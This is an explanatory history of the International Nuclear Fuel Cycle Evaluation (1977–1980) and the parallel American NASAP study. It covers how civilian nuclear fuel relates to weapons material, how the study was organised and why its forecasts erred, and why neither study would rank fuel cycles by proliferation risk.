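# The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation and the limits of technical fixes for proliferation

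## How civilian nuclear fuel can become weapons material

Experts from more than sixty countries worked on the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), a technical study of civilian nuclear power, between October 1977 and February 1980. Power stations and atomic bombs depend on the same few materials, and some of the same plants can serve both. Governments wanted to know how far nuclear power could spread without helping more states to build weapons, and whether a different choice of reactors, fuels and processes would help. Proliferation usually means a state acquiring nuclear weapons it did not have; theft of material by a terrorist or criminal group is a separate danger. In its summary of the results, *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980), the Commission of the European Communities gave new technical processes only a limited role, behind institutional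 arrangements and better inspection.

The nuclear fuel cycle is the series of steps that takes uranium from the ground, through a reactor and on to disposal or reuse.

### From the mine to fresh fuel

Natural uranium consists mainly of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in today's reactors. Mills crush the ore, which may contain as little as 0.1 per cent uranium, and leach it to produce a concentrate called yellowcake. Neither the ore nor the yellowcake is usable in a weapon. A large power reactor needs about 200 tonnes of yellowcake a year, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview*.

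Most power reactors need a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, so the next step is enrichment. A tonne of fresh fuel for a pressurised water reactor contains about 35 kg of uranium-235, or 3.5 per cent, according to *Spent fuel composition*, a page from the French nuclear physics institute IN2P3. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep civilian material out of weapons, classes uranium below 20 per cent as low-enriched. A state would have to process it further to use it in a weapon. Uranium at 20 per cent or above is highly enriched, and the agency classes it as "direct use" material because a weapon-maker could use it without enriching it further or putting it through a reactor.

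Ordinary fresh fuel is therefore not weapons-usable, but the plant that made it may need only a modification to produce material that is. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Proliferation and Civilian Nuclear Power* (1980), the summary of an American study that ran alongside INFCE, calls a plant "sensitive" if it can make weapons-usable material or if its owner could easily adapt it to do so. Some civilian reactors, many of them for research, normally run on highly enriched uranium rather than low-enriched fuel.

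### In the reactor and after it

Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and decays, in two steps, into plutonium-239. This happens in any reactor containing uranium-238, whatever the owner's intentions. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Plutonium*, more than half of the new plutonium splits inside the reactor and supplies about a third of its heat. The rest comes out in the spent fuel. Each tonne of spent fuel contains about 940 kg of uranium-238, 10 kg of uranium-235, a little over 30 kg of fission products (the fragments of split atoms) and about 11 kg of plutonium.

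An ordinary power programme first produces weapons-usable material, plutonium, in its spent fuel, where it is very inconvenient to use. Fission products make the fuel hot and highly radioactive, so the operator has to cool it in a pool of water. The IAEA still counts the plutonium as direct-use material, but puts it in a separate "irradiated" category because extracting it takes more time and effort.

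In a once-through cycle, the owner stores the spent fuel and eventually disposes of it, and the plutonium never leaves the fuel. In a closed cycle, the owner sends the spent fuel to a reprocessing plant, which recovers the plutonium or uranium for reuse.

The nuclear industry and its critics have disputed for decades whether plutonium from power reactors can be used in bombs. Fuel that stays in a reactor for years builds up plutonium-240, an isotope that emits neutrons that can start a bomb's chain reaction too early and reduce the yield. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021) defines weapons-grade plutonium as containing less than 7 per cent plutonium-240 and reactor-grade as containing 19 per cent or more. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, calls reactor-grade plutonium "entirely unsuitable" for a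 bomb but concedes on the same page that it can be made to explode. In a passage reprinted in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plutonium Separation in Nuclear Power Programs* (2015), American weapon designers put the assured yield of even a first-generation design at one or a few kilotons, each equal to a thousand tonnes of TNT, which is low by military standards but would be catastrophic in a city. The IAEA exempts plutonium from safeguards only if it contains 80 per cent or more of the rare isotope plutonium-238, and ordinary power reactors do not produce such plutonium.

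### Reprocessing and plutonium fuel

A reprocessing plant chops up spent fuel rods, dissolves their contents in hot nitric acid and mixes in an organic solvent, which draws off the uranium and plutonium and leaves the fission products behind. Further rounds of extraction purify the product. Workers can then handle the separated plutonium with modest protection, and a thief or a government no longer has to get past lethal radiation to reach it.

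The separated plutonium then goes into fresh fuel, most commonly mixed oxide fuel (MOX), a blend of uranium oxide with roughly 5 to 8 per cent plutonium. The World Nuclear Association correctly notes that MOX could not explode as it stands. But the IAEA treats fresh MOX as direct-use material because its owner could recover the plutonium chemically, without enrichment and without the radiation that makes spent fuel hard to handle.

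Countries wanted to separate plutonium to fuel breeder reactors, which turn uranium-238 into plutonium faster than they consume plutonium. In principle, a breeder programme could get about a hundred times as much energy from each kilogram of natural uranium as conventional reactors. During the 1960s the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission promoted breeders as the answer to a coming uranium shortage, and as late as 1975 analysts at the IAEA warned that known and estimated low-cost uranium resources would run out by about 2000. The International Panel on Fissile Materials points out that these forecasts were wrong, but nobody could be sure of that at the time. A country that believed them had a legitimate reason to build a reprocessing plant, and if breeders had become widespread, separated plutonium would have been traded routinely.

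### How much is enough for a bomb

IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency also estimates conversion time, the time a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

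| Material | Where it occurs | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural and low-enriched uranium | Mine to fresh fuel | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | Reactor and storage pool | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Separated plutonium oxide, fresh MOX | Reprocessing plant onwards | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium metal | Not a normal power-reactor fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days |

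These times are planning figures for inspectors, not forecasts. They assume that the state has already built and tested everything it needs for the conversion, and they leave out transport and final assembly.

The significant quantity is more than the minimum a bomb requires, though it is often mistaken for that minimum, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. It includes an allowance for losses in manufacture, and the U.S. Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. The IAEA's figure reflects money and politics as well as physics. Moore notes that halving it would mean inspecting about twice as often, which an underfunded agency could hardly afford.

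A large light-water reactor, the most common type, discharges roughly a few dozen bombs' worth of plutonium a year. By the World Nuclear Association's figures, a reactor with an output of 1,000 megawatts of electricity discharges about 25 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing up to 290 kg of plutonium, or a little under 1.2 per cent. At 8 kg per significant quantity, that is about 36 significant quantities. Under lower assumptions of 20 tonnes of fuel and 1 per cent plutonium, the total would be 200 kg, or 25 significant quantities. A British minister gave a higher figure in December 1977, telling Parliament that a pressurised water reactor of this size would produce 0.35 tonnes of plutonium a year if it ran without stopping, or nearly 44 significant quantities (Hansard, 1977).

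A reprocessing plant collects the spent fuel from several such reactors in one place. Japan's plant at Tokai, which opened in 1977 and was small by later standards, was designed to process 200 tonnes of fuel a year. If the fuel contained 1 per cent plutonium, the plant could separate 2 tonnes of it a year, or 250 significant quantities, in a form that could be made into weapon parts in a few weeks.

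### India's test and the plants for sale

Most of this was a theoretical concern until May 1974, when India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. India had fueled the reactor with its own uranium, which presumably let it avoid the safeguards terms of its agreement with Canada without violating them, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* (1977), a study for the U.S. Congress. Safeguards are the accounting, surveillance and inspection meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material. India had justified separating the plutonium mainly by citing its plans for breeder reactors.

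The suppliers were alarmed because little of this had looked like a weapons programme before the explosion. Foreign governments had provided the reactor and the heavy water under a policy of encouraging peaceful use, and India justified reprocessing with a reason that Washington itself had promoted through the 1960s. The test was weaker evidence about power stations, since the plutonium came from a research reactor, but it showed that a state with irradiated uranium and a plant to reprocess it could make a nuclear explosive.

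According to the U.S. Department of Energy's chronology, the main exporting countries first met in London that same year to work out common rules. Meanwhile, the trade was moving towards the types of plant that worried them. West Germany agreed in 1975 to supply Brazil with technology for most of the fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing, and in 1976 France agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant. Both deals provided for IAEA safeguards, but how much reassurance these gave depended on the buyer. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's leader at the time, reportedly said later that he had planned to use a safeguarded reprocessing plant to acquire a nuclear weapons capability.

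The Department of Energy argued that a civilian nuclear programme, unlike a secret one, gives a state a legitimate reason for each step towards a bomb. A government could move closer to a weapon through steps that all made sense as energy policy, perhaps without having decided on weapons at the outset, and other countries would have little time to react once its purpose became plain. There were still serious reasons to worry less about civilian power. The department acknowledged that every weapons programme up to then had used material and facilities outside international safeguards. A determined government could also build a small reactor and reprocessing plant for the purpose, at a cost that the Office of Technology Assessment put at about $100 million over five years. The department's argument seems right, but it shows only that the civilian route was worth narrowing, not that narrowing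 it would stop a state with another route open.

### Carter's proposal

American policy began to shift against reprocessing before Jimmy Carter took office. In 1976 President Ford announced that the United States would not go ahead with reprocessing unless there was sound reason to think the world could overcome the proliferation risks, according to a fact sheet in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Carter had come out against reprocessing early in his campaign, partly to win credit with environmentalists, according to *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* (2002).

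On 7 April 1977 Carter announced that the United States would indefinitely defer the commercial reprocessing and recycling of its own plutonium, delay commercial breeder reactors, and keep its embargo on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. It would also expand its capacity to enrich uranium and guarantee fuel deliveries to other countries, which would weaken one argument for building sensitive plants of their own. It would fund research on fuel cycles that gave no direct access to weapons-usable material. Finally, Carter promised to explore an international evaluation programme, whose aims would include developing such cycles and assuring countries of fuel and of storage for spent fuel. The leaders of the main Western economies accepted the idea "in principle" at their London summit on 7 and 8 May.

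In his *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (1977), Carter described the problem as how to reduce the risk "without forgoing the tangible benefits of nuclear power". Technical redesign was attractive because it seemed to promise both, but it was largely untried. *Control of Proliferation*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1977 study, listed less vulnerable reactors and plants among the possible controls and noted that no country yet appeared to be giving them much emphasis. Such designs would have to guard against both theft and diversion by the government itself. The chapter pointed out that a government that buys a nuclear plant wants to keep thieves out as much as the seller does, but no longer shares the seller's interest in protecting the material when it is the one diverting it. The study that opened in Washington in October 1977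 therefore had to consider whether civilian nuclear technology could be changed so that it did not lead to weapons, which depended partly on engineering and partly on who owned the plant.

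## How the evaluation was organised and what it assumed

Delegates from 40 countries and four international organisations met in Washington from 19 to 21 October 1977 to turn Carter's proposal into a programme of work. They divided the subject among eight working groups, and governments volunteered to chair them. Skjoldebrand, who coordinated the IAEA's technical contributions to the study, gives the full list in *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*.

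| Group | Subject | Co-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fuel and heavy water availability | Canada, Egypt, India |
| 2 | Enrichment availability | France, West Germany, Iran |
| 3 | Assurances of long-term supply | Australia, Philippines, Switzerland |
| 4 | Reprocessing, plutonium handling, recycle | Japan, United Kingdom |
| 5 | Fast breeders | Belgium, Italy, Soviet Union |
| 6 | Spent fuel management | Argentina, Spain |
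| 7 | Waste management and disposal | Finland, Netherlands, Sweden |
| 8 | Advanced fuel cycle and reactor concepts | South Korea, Romania, United States |

Several of the chairs had a direct interest in their subject. India, whose 1974 test had alarmed the suppliers, co-chaired the group on uranium and heavy water. Japan, which had just opened its plant at Tokai, and Britain, which sold reprocessing to foreign customers, co-chaired the group on reprocessing. The United States co-chaired only the group on advanced fuel cycles and reactors. Governments committed to plutonium were therefore well placed to shape what INFCE wrote about it, but this does not prove that the chairs slanted the reports. Two or three governments shared each post, and the Commission of the European Communities recorded that every participant could contribute to the groups on an equal footing.

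The 22 co-chairs also formed a Technical Co-ordinating Committee, which met nine times. They elected Abram Chayes, a professor on the American delegation who had presided over the Washington conference, as temporary chairman and reconfirmed him at each meeting. The first plenary conference met in November 1978. The final one, in Vienna on 25–27 February 1980, received eight volumes of working-group reports and the committee's summary and overview.

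By then 66 countries and five international organisations were taking part in INFCE. Skjoldebrand counted 134 working-group meetings and some 25,000 pages of reports. *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* (1980), an article in *Energy Policy*, gives much lower totals of 61 meetings and 46 countries, with 519 experts from those countries. Some countries may have joined without sending experts to a working group, and one count of meetings may include subgroups that the other leaves out.

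The exporters' talks in London had brought together only countries that sold nuclear technology. INFCE also included buyers, some of whose intentions worried other countries. Among them were Pakistan, India, Iraq and South Africa, which American officials gave as examples of "problem countries" in *Nonproliferation Planning Assumptions* (1980), a paper for the White House's Policy Review Committee.

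### Rules that made agreement possible

The Washington communiqué defined INFCE as a technical and analytical study, not a negotiation, which helped governments with sharply different policies work together. In *Non-Proliferation Policy Progress Report*, an early 1978 memorandum to Carter, Secretary of State Vance reported only minor polemics, though American officials had feared worse. He described the aim as developing a consensus, not solving immediate problems.

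The technical remit also excluded motives. In *Summary of INFCE Overview Report*, Hanrahan (1980) explained to the members of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission that INFCE dealt with the technical ways a country might misuse its fuel cycle to carry out a decision to build weapons. The study did not examine why a government would make that decision or what might dissuade it. It also did not fully compare safety and environmental effects, although the groups checked whether each activity could meet accepted standards.

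Participants did not have to accept the results, so a government could let a sentence it disliked stand and go on with its own policy. Gerard Smith, Carter's special representative for non-proliferation, told the final plenary that he did not mean to imply that the United States, or any other nation, agreed with every statement in the report. Hanrahan wrote his summary partly because people were already claiming that the United States agreed with passages that seemed to favour reprocessing.

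While it ran, the study also gave Washington a reason to postpone awkward choices. Vance and Smith (1980), in *Nonproliferation Strategy for 1980 and Beyond*, listed major decisions that the government had deferred until INFCE was over, including whether to let France, Britain and Japan reprocess fuel of American origin. According to the PRC paper, licensing proceedings on the wide-scale use of plutonium fuel in the United States had also stopped during the study. Vance and Smith credited INFCE with easing tensions over nuclear policy "at least for its duration". This was probably partly because the hardest questions had been postponed.

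Another rule did more to shape the evaluation's content. The communiqué called for "mutual respect for each country's choices and decisions in this field", and said that the work should not jeopardise existing fuel cycle policies or contracts, provided that agreed safeguards applied. Although this formally protected every country equally, in practice it helped those that already had reprocessing or breeder programmes, because a finding that such programmes were too dangerous would have judged choices that the participants had promised to respect. Carter had set out to challenge those choices, but Vance told him that among the major industrialised states only Canada and Australia joined the United States in questioning whether reprocessing and early commercial breeders were inevitable.

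The working groups reported by consensus. The final plenary noted with satisfaction that none of the eight reports came with a separate or dissenting view, but added that this did not mean every member agreed with every word. Consensus gave the American minority some protection, since the majority could not simply leave out its position. But it also produced text that set opposing views side by side, so each side could quote the part it preferred. In Hanrahan's summary, for example, a passage on plutonium from commercial reactors first describes it as an unattractive route to weapons compared with plutonium from a dedicated military programme, then notes that the U.S. government had declared such plutonium usable in weapons and that no other nuclear-weapon state had challenged this.

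The reports also contained no policy recommendations, which the plenary attributed to INFCE's non-political character. The working groups could describe a measure and judge how much it would help, but they could not tell any government to adopt it.

### Forecasts that favoured plutonium

INFCE had to estimate how much nuclear power the world would build, because this determined how much uranium reactors would need and whether it made sense to recover plutonium from their spent fuel. Its projections covered the world outside the communist countries and drew on national estimates by IAEA members and on studies by two other international energy agencies. Governments planning large programmes had little reason to submit low estimates. Hanrahan compared the results with the July 1979 projections of the Energy Information Administration, the statistical arm of the U.S. Department of Energy. The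 figures are in gigawatts of electrical capacity (GWe), and a large reactor supplies about one.

| Year | INFCE | Energy Information Administration |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 245–274 | 216–247 |
| 1990 | 373–462 | 305–376 |
| 1995 | 550–770 | 418–552 |
| 2000 | 850–1,200 | 550–750 |

Up to 1995, INFCE's low estimate is almost the same as the high American one. By 2000, it is 100 GWe higher.

INFCE expected reactors to need between 117,000 and 208,000 short tons of uranium oxide a year by 2000, depending on growth and the mix of reactors. (A short ton is 907 kg.) Mines could produce about 50,700 short tons in 1978. Under the best conditions, annual output might peak at 143,000 to 156,000 in the 1990s, after which it would fall to 26,000 by 2025 as known deposits ran down. INFCE thought the industry should be able to meet demand until 2000 with enough exploration and investment. But it warned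 that most of the new production would have to come from undiscovered deposits, and that some of the more speculative ones might not come into use until after 2025.

Anyone who accepted both forecasts had a good reason to want breeders. According to the reports, recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would bring little economic advantage, but in breeders the advantage could be considerable if their capital and fuel costs came down far enough. The Commission of the European Communities argued that regions that imported their uranium should use it as efficiently as possible because supply was so uncertain, and that fast breeders could play a major part in this in the long term. A breeder needs plutonium from a reprocessing plant before it can start. INFCE expected the world to be able to reprocess 9,000 to 10,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year by 2000, 45 to 50 times the design capacity of the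 Tokai plant.

There were signs at the time that the growth figures were too high. *Out of the frying pan into the PWR* (1978), a Nature article by a critic of nuclear power, reported that in 1977 American utilities ordered two reactors, cancelled four and deferred 26. It added that official forecasts of American capacity in 2000 were falling so fast that a straight line through them would already have reached zero. That extrapolation is a debating trick, but the article also pointed to equally steep falls in Canada, which are harder to dismiss because Canada had none of the American regulatory problems. Officials had noticed too. Speier (1979), in *Possible Update of INFCE Nuclear Forecasts*, drew up a "scorecard" of adjustments to INFCE's numbers. Shortly before the final plenary, Smith advised Carter that the projections were "outdated and much too high", and that there was far less need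 for early commercial breeders than parts of the report suggested.

In May 1980 the PRC paper listed the trends running against the plutonium economy: slipping demand, larger estimates of uranium reserves, more efficient conventional reactors, and rising capital costs for breeders. According to the paper, uranium production could probably keep existing reactor types supplied at least into the first quarter of the twenty-first century.

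Nuclear capacity turned out lower than either forecast. At the end of 2000 the world had about 350 GWe. Excluding China and the former communist countries of Europe, which leaves roughly the area both forecasts covered, the total was about 300 GWe. That is little more than a third of INFCE's low figure and just over half of the Energy Information Administration's. Uranium became cheap instead of scarce. Its spot price fell from above $40 a pound in the late 1970s to below $10 in 2000, even before allowing for inflation.

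These errors badly weaken the reports' economic case for breeders, and therefore the main reason for building reprocessing plants to supply them. They do much less damage to INFCE's findings on technical measures, because a state's ability to purify a diluted material, or to switch off a barrier in a plant it owns, does not depend on how many reactors the world has.

### The American balance sheet of November 1979

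Three months before the final plenary, the "conventional view" among the officials handling INFCE in Washington was that the United States would win some points and lose others, according to the *INFCE Status Report* of 14 November 1979.

They counted four gains from INFCE. It acknowledged that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors had only marginal economic advantages. It played down developing countries' need for reprocessing and breeder reactors. It found that spent fuel could be disposed of directly, and that reprocessing offered no advantage in dealing with waste. Participants also agreed on lowering the enrichment of research reactor fuel.

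The losses were more serious. The officials thought INFCE had "grossly exaggerated" nuclear growth, seriously underestimated future uranium supplies and made a strong economic case for the breeder. They also thought it had played down the proliferation risks of breeders and plutonium recycling, coming "close to saying all fuel cycles are equal". In their view, it had treated safeguards and vague institutional measures as an adequate answer.

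Events proved the officials right about growth and uranium. Their complaint about safeguards and institutions is harder to assess, because Washington had no technical solution to offer instead. In *Nonproliferation*, a July 1979 memorandum to Carter, Smith had already predicted that INFCE would produce no fuel-cycle or hardware "fixes" that would significantly reduce the potential for diversion to weapons. He proposed to build on safeguards, international storage of plutonium and multinational institutions. Four months later, his colleagues listed much the same remedies as a loss.

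### NASAP, the American study

The United States also ran its own study, the Nonproliferation Alternative Systems Assessment Program (NASAP). It began in late 1976, before Carter took office, and the government restructured it to fit his policy statement of April 1977. A division of the Department of Energy's office for reactor programmes carried it out. The State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission helped shape the analysis and reviewed the results.

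Seven national laboratories, 13 independent research organisations, ten nuclear companies and five universities prepared more than 50 studies for NASAP. An outside panel chaired by Henry Rowen of Stanford University reviewed the work periodically. Its members ranged from executives of the engineering company Bechtel and the utility Commonwealth Edison to Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

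The Department of Energy gave NASAP a more specific task than INFCE's. It was to recommend which civilian nuclear systems and institutions the United States should develop, and possibly deploy, to make proliferation harder. Analysts assessed the "proliferation resistance" of whole nuclear power systems, each consisting of a reactor and its fuel cycle. They defined this as the system's capacity to inhibit, impede or prevent the diversion of its materials or plants to military use. For each system they asked what money, skills and equipment a proliferator would need, how long the work would take, how likely other countries were to detect it, and what consequences detection would bring. Separate assessments covered uranium supply, commercial prospects, costs, safety and licensing, and whether other countries might accept the alternatives.

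Like INFCE, NASAP left out the reasons particular countries might want weapons. It also did not assess other routes to a bomb, although its analysts studied dedicated military facilities for comparison. Its cost comparisons covered only the United States, which had more uranium than Japan or most of Western Europe and so less to gain from breeders.

The two studies differed most in who had to agree with the conclusions. INFCE's reports had to satisfy France, Japan and the Soviet Union as well as the United States. The Department of Energy took sole responsibility for NASAP's reports and stated that they did not represent a consensus even among the contributors. The department drew on INFCE's work and invited public comments on a draft, but did not need anyone's consent. It could therefore write that, although every fuel cycle carried some proliferation risk, fuel cycles "can differ significantly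 in their degree of resistance to abuse".

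## Why the study would not rank fuel cycles by risk

INFCE's participants could agree on which steps in the fuel cycle were most open to misuse. Hanrahan lists these "sensitive points" as fresh fuel, enrichment plants, reactors, stored spent fuel, and reprocessing together with plutonium storage and mixed oxide fuel production. INFCE did not regard waste disposal as sensitive. It was much harder to conclude from this list that one whole fuel cycle was more dangerous than another.

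### What a state could misuse at each point

A state could divert fresh fuel before loading it into a reactor. INFCE judged that fuel of low or medium enrichment would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon, but that fuel containing highly enriched uranium or plutonium would not. In 1980 the problem with highly enriched uranium lay mostly in research reactors. The U.S. Department of Energy counted more than 150 of them running on weapons-grade uranium, and about 5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium moving in international trade each year, or 180 significant quantities at 90 per cent enrichment. Fresh plutonium fuel was still rare, but it would be traded routinely if closed cycles spread.

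The owner of a civilian enrichment plant could obtain highly enriched uranium by altering the plant to make it. The owner could also divert low-enriched uranium, for which some of the enrichment work is already done, to another plant for further enrichment. INFCE saw the main risk in diversion and thought altering a civilian plant extremely difficult. The U.S. Department of Energy, however, found that every enrichment technology can produce highly enriched uranium, though the cost, time and visibility of doing so differ greatly. It rated gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, as riskier than gaseous diffusion, which pushes the gas through porous barriers. According to its *First Annual Report on Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (1979), diffusion was too costly and complex to be a serious choice for a country building a plant only for weapons. INFCE's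 judgement on alterations therefore looks too broad, since it applied equally to both technologies.

INFCE treated fuel inside an operating reactor as the smallest concern, but there are exceptions. Operators of Canada's CANDU reactors change the fuel while the reactors are running, so the Department of Energy wanted special systems to verify how much fuel went in and out.

A state could remove spent fuel from a storage pool and extract the plutonium in a plant elsewhere. INFCE considered the fuel's high radiation an important obstacle to this. Its working group on spent fuel thought existing laws and institutions were adequate to minimise the risk, but pointed out that no international framework assured countries of access to their spent fuel or of help in managing it. This mattered because a country with full storage pools and nowhere to send the fuel has a reason to reprocess it.

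Reprocessing, plutonium storage and fuel fabrication give a state the most direct opportunity to get material for weapons. It could take small amounts from the solutions and powders passing through a plant, which inspectors find harder to account for than whole fuel assemblies, or it could openly seize a store of separated plutonium. It could also keep the plutonium without taking any step that unambiguously pointed to weapons. More than ten countries already had some reprocessing capacity under national control, including pilot plants. INFCE concluded that if reprocessing developed, countries would have to protect the material with the best technical measures, safeguards and institutions, but it did not say that these countries should stop reprocessing.

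### The dispute over power-reactor plutonium

The importance of these last plants depends on whether plutonium from power reactors can be used in a bomb. If it couldn't, closed cycles would lose most of their disadvantage. INFCE's consensus text called it an unattractive route to weapons compared with a dedicated military programme, but also recorded the American view that it was usable. These statements are compatible, because a material can be a poor choice for a weapons programme and still work in a weapon.

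The U.S. Department of Energy accepted both points. It thought that an independent military programme would probably avoid commercial-grade plutonium, but that a country might use it "in certain circumstances". It therefore treated all separated plutonium as weapons-usable in its assessments, whatever the mix of isotopes. INFCE's members seem to have held a similar view, since they would have had little reason to list plutonium stores as sensitive if they had believed the contents harmless.

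The main disagreement was over how much reassurance to take from the word "unattractive". The Commission of the European Communities took considerable reassurance from a similar comparison, reporting that INFCE had stressed that peaceful nuclear energy was neither the easiest nor the cheapest way to make weapons. This is correct for a government starting with nothing, since it would be foolish to build power stations and a commercial reprocessing plant to get a few bombs. But the Department of Energy pointed out that the comparison changes once the civilian plants exist. A small military programme may cost much less than a whole civilian fuel cycle but much more than misusing one the country already has.

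A government's choice between commercial plutonium and a dedicated programme depends on time as well as money. A government that can wait several years may prefer to build a production reactor and make better plutonium. But if a government in a crisis has tonnes of commercial plutonium in store, its alternative to using it is to have no weapon for those years. INFCE's comparison with a dedicated programme is little help in judging such a government, which other countries would have the least time to stop.

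### Why no single ranking would hold

According to the Commission of the European Communities, INFCE found that the risks of different fuel cycles cannot be compared in the abstract because they depend on specific factors, most of which change. NASAP, the parallel American study, provides examples.

One difficulty was that the cycles were at different stages of development. Light-water reactors on the once-through cycle were already in service around the world. INFCE judged that countries could deploy a significant number of breeders by 2000, and that cycles using thorium, another metal that reactors can convert into fuel, would probably not be commercially available until later. An analyst in 1980 had to compare plants that inspectors already knew with plants that existed mainly as designs. The future plants did well if the analyst assumed the improved safeguards that their supporters promised,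 but badly if the analyst assumed the safeguards of 1980.

The ranking also depends on how much of the fuel cycle a country has on its own territory. NASAP's analysts considered countries that had only reactors and storage separately from countries that had every plant in the cycle. The difference in risk between these two cases can be as large as the difference between one fuel cycle and another.

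| Fuel cycle | Plants in the country | Nearest material or plant of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Once-through | Reactors and spent-fuel storage | Plutonium locked in radioactive spent fuel |
| Once-through | Reactors, storage and enrichment | A plant that could make highly enriched uranium |
| Closed | Reactors and storage, with plutonium fuel made abroad | Plutonium in imported fresh fuel |
| Closed | Reactors, storage, reprocessing and fuel fabrication | Separated plutonium |

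Almost everyone would agree that a country with only once-through reactors poses less proliferation risk than one with its own reprocessing plant. It is much less clear whether a once-through country with a centrifuge plant poses less risk than one that imports small batches of plutonium fuel and sends its spent fuel abroad. The U.S. Department of Energy considered plutonium cycles significantly less vulnerable when a country had only the reactors and relied on a few large plants elsewhere to make or reprocess its fuel. Putting those plants under multinational control could reduce the risk further. The rules about who owns and runs the plants would then affect the risk as much as the choice of fuel.

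The relative difficulty of barriers can also change over time. The department judged that in 1980 it was harder to enrich fresh fuel to weapons-usable levels than to separate plutonium from spent fuel, because information and trained people were easier to find for chemical work. It added that this could change, particularly if enrichment plants became widespread. A ranking that relied on the difficulty of enrichment would then be out of date, even if the reactors had not changed.

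Even at a single date, the weakest step in a fuel cycle depends on the threat. The department thought that the most sensitive step might be bulk-handling plants if a government was diverting material secretly, and was probably stores of separated plutonium if it was doing so openly. For theft by a non-state group, the department named transport. Securing transport does little to stop a government from taking plutonium from its own store.

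Because of these problems, NASAP's analysts decided not to produce a score. Some factors, such as institutions, could not be measured. Others could be measured but had no common unit. Nobody knows, for example, how many extra weeks of work for a proliferator are worth a ten per cent higher chance of detection. "There is no 'proliferation resistance index,'" the department wrote, and it did not find it useful to rank the cycles quantitatively. Later analysts built many scoring methods, but according to an article in NS Energy, a trade publication, all of them are to some degree subjective, and much of their benefit comes from the debate needed to agree on a score. American officials were still unsure enough about such methods to have the National Academies study the extent and limits of technical analysis of proliferation risk.

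INFCE's participants had promised to respect one another's fuel cycle policies, which surely made a ranking unwelcome. But there is fairly good evidence that fuel cycles were also hard to rank by risk. The Department of Energy rejected a general index even though it needed no foreign government's approval and had every political reason to show that plutonium was worse.

### No cycle free of risk, and none ruled out

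According to the Commission of the European Communities, INFCE concluded from this reasoning that no fuel cycle is totally free of proliferation risk and that none is in itself incompatible with the aims of non-proliferation. There was also no universal model that every country should adopt, since countries also had to weigh their economies, industries, environments and especially their energy needs.

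Writers often paraphrase all this as "no fuel cycle is proliferation-proof", which leaves out the part that supporters of reprocessing valued. GAO (1979), the audit office of the U.S. Congress, had already found that there was "no proliferation-proof reactor technology" nine months before INFCE ended. It had also found no technology clearly superior once it included cost, licensing, the environment and other criteria. It concluded that Congress should not rule out the breeder, at least for the time being. The lack of a perfect option could therefore be an argument for keeping the breeder, despite the controversy over it.

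Soviet participants made a stronger claim than the one the Commission reported. Morozov, Troyanov and Inyutin (1980), in *State of and problems in the nuclear power fuel cycle*, wrote that INFCE had confirmed that no fuel cycle was proof against proliferation. They added that all the cycles then in use were sufficiently secure, provided that countries took certain measures and applied effective safeguards. The Commission's claim that a cycle is not inherently incompatible with non-proliferation leaves open whether existing safeguards are good enough for it. The Soviet wording makes that question sound settled, although most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as effective safeguards.

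### NASAP's comparison

Although it rejected an index, the U.S. Department of Energy concluded that the once-through light-water cycle, with spent fuel in interim storage, resisted proliferation better than cycles that involved work with highly enriched uranium or pure plutonium. Its main reason was that the once-through cycle "does not involve directly weapons-usable material" at any stage. The word "directly" matters because the spent fuel does contain plutonium. The department expected the total amount of plutonium in the world to be much the same whichever cycle countries chose in the foreseeable future. The choice would instead affect the plutonium's form and how well anyone could control it. A closed cycle would send separated plutonium through plants, stores and vehicles.

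The comparison was even clearer for theft. The department believed that only the most sophisticated groups could exploit once-through cycles, while a wide range of groups could exploit closed cycles.

The department found no cycle commercially deployable in the next few decades that would be more resistant to proliferation than the once-through light-water cycle. This finding assumed that the spent fuel would be under safeguards and that the existing suppliers would continue to provide enrichment. The department used the once-through cycle as its benchmark, but did not claim that the cycle's risk was acceptable.

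These conditions remove most of the apparent conflict with INFCE, which had refused to give a ranking that would hold for every country and period. NASAP compared particular systems under the arrangements of 1980 and a few decades after. Engineers can also narrow the comparison to physical design. Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory (2019) wanted designers to demonstrate proliferation resistance in the system itself, for example by avoiding the production or separation of high-quality fissile material. On separation, at least, a once-through cycle has a clear advantage over one that reprocesses.

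INFCE's own findings suggest a rough ranking for the near term. INFCE thought existing reactors on the once-through cycle could be adequately resistant to proliferation in the short and medium term if appropriate safeguards covered enrichment, fuel fabrication and spent-fuel storage. For reprocessing, it asked for the best measures available. It could have said openly that reprocessing needed more protection because it carried more risk, which would have been consistent with its argument against permanent rankings. The United States had submitted a paper on the subject to the working groups on breeders and advanced reactors in September 1978, so the participants knew the American case.

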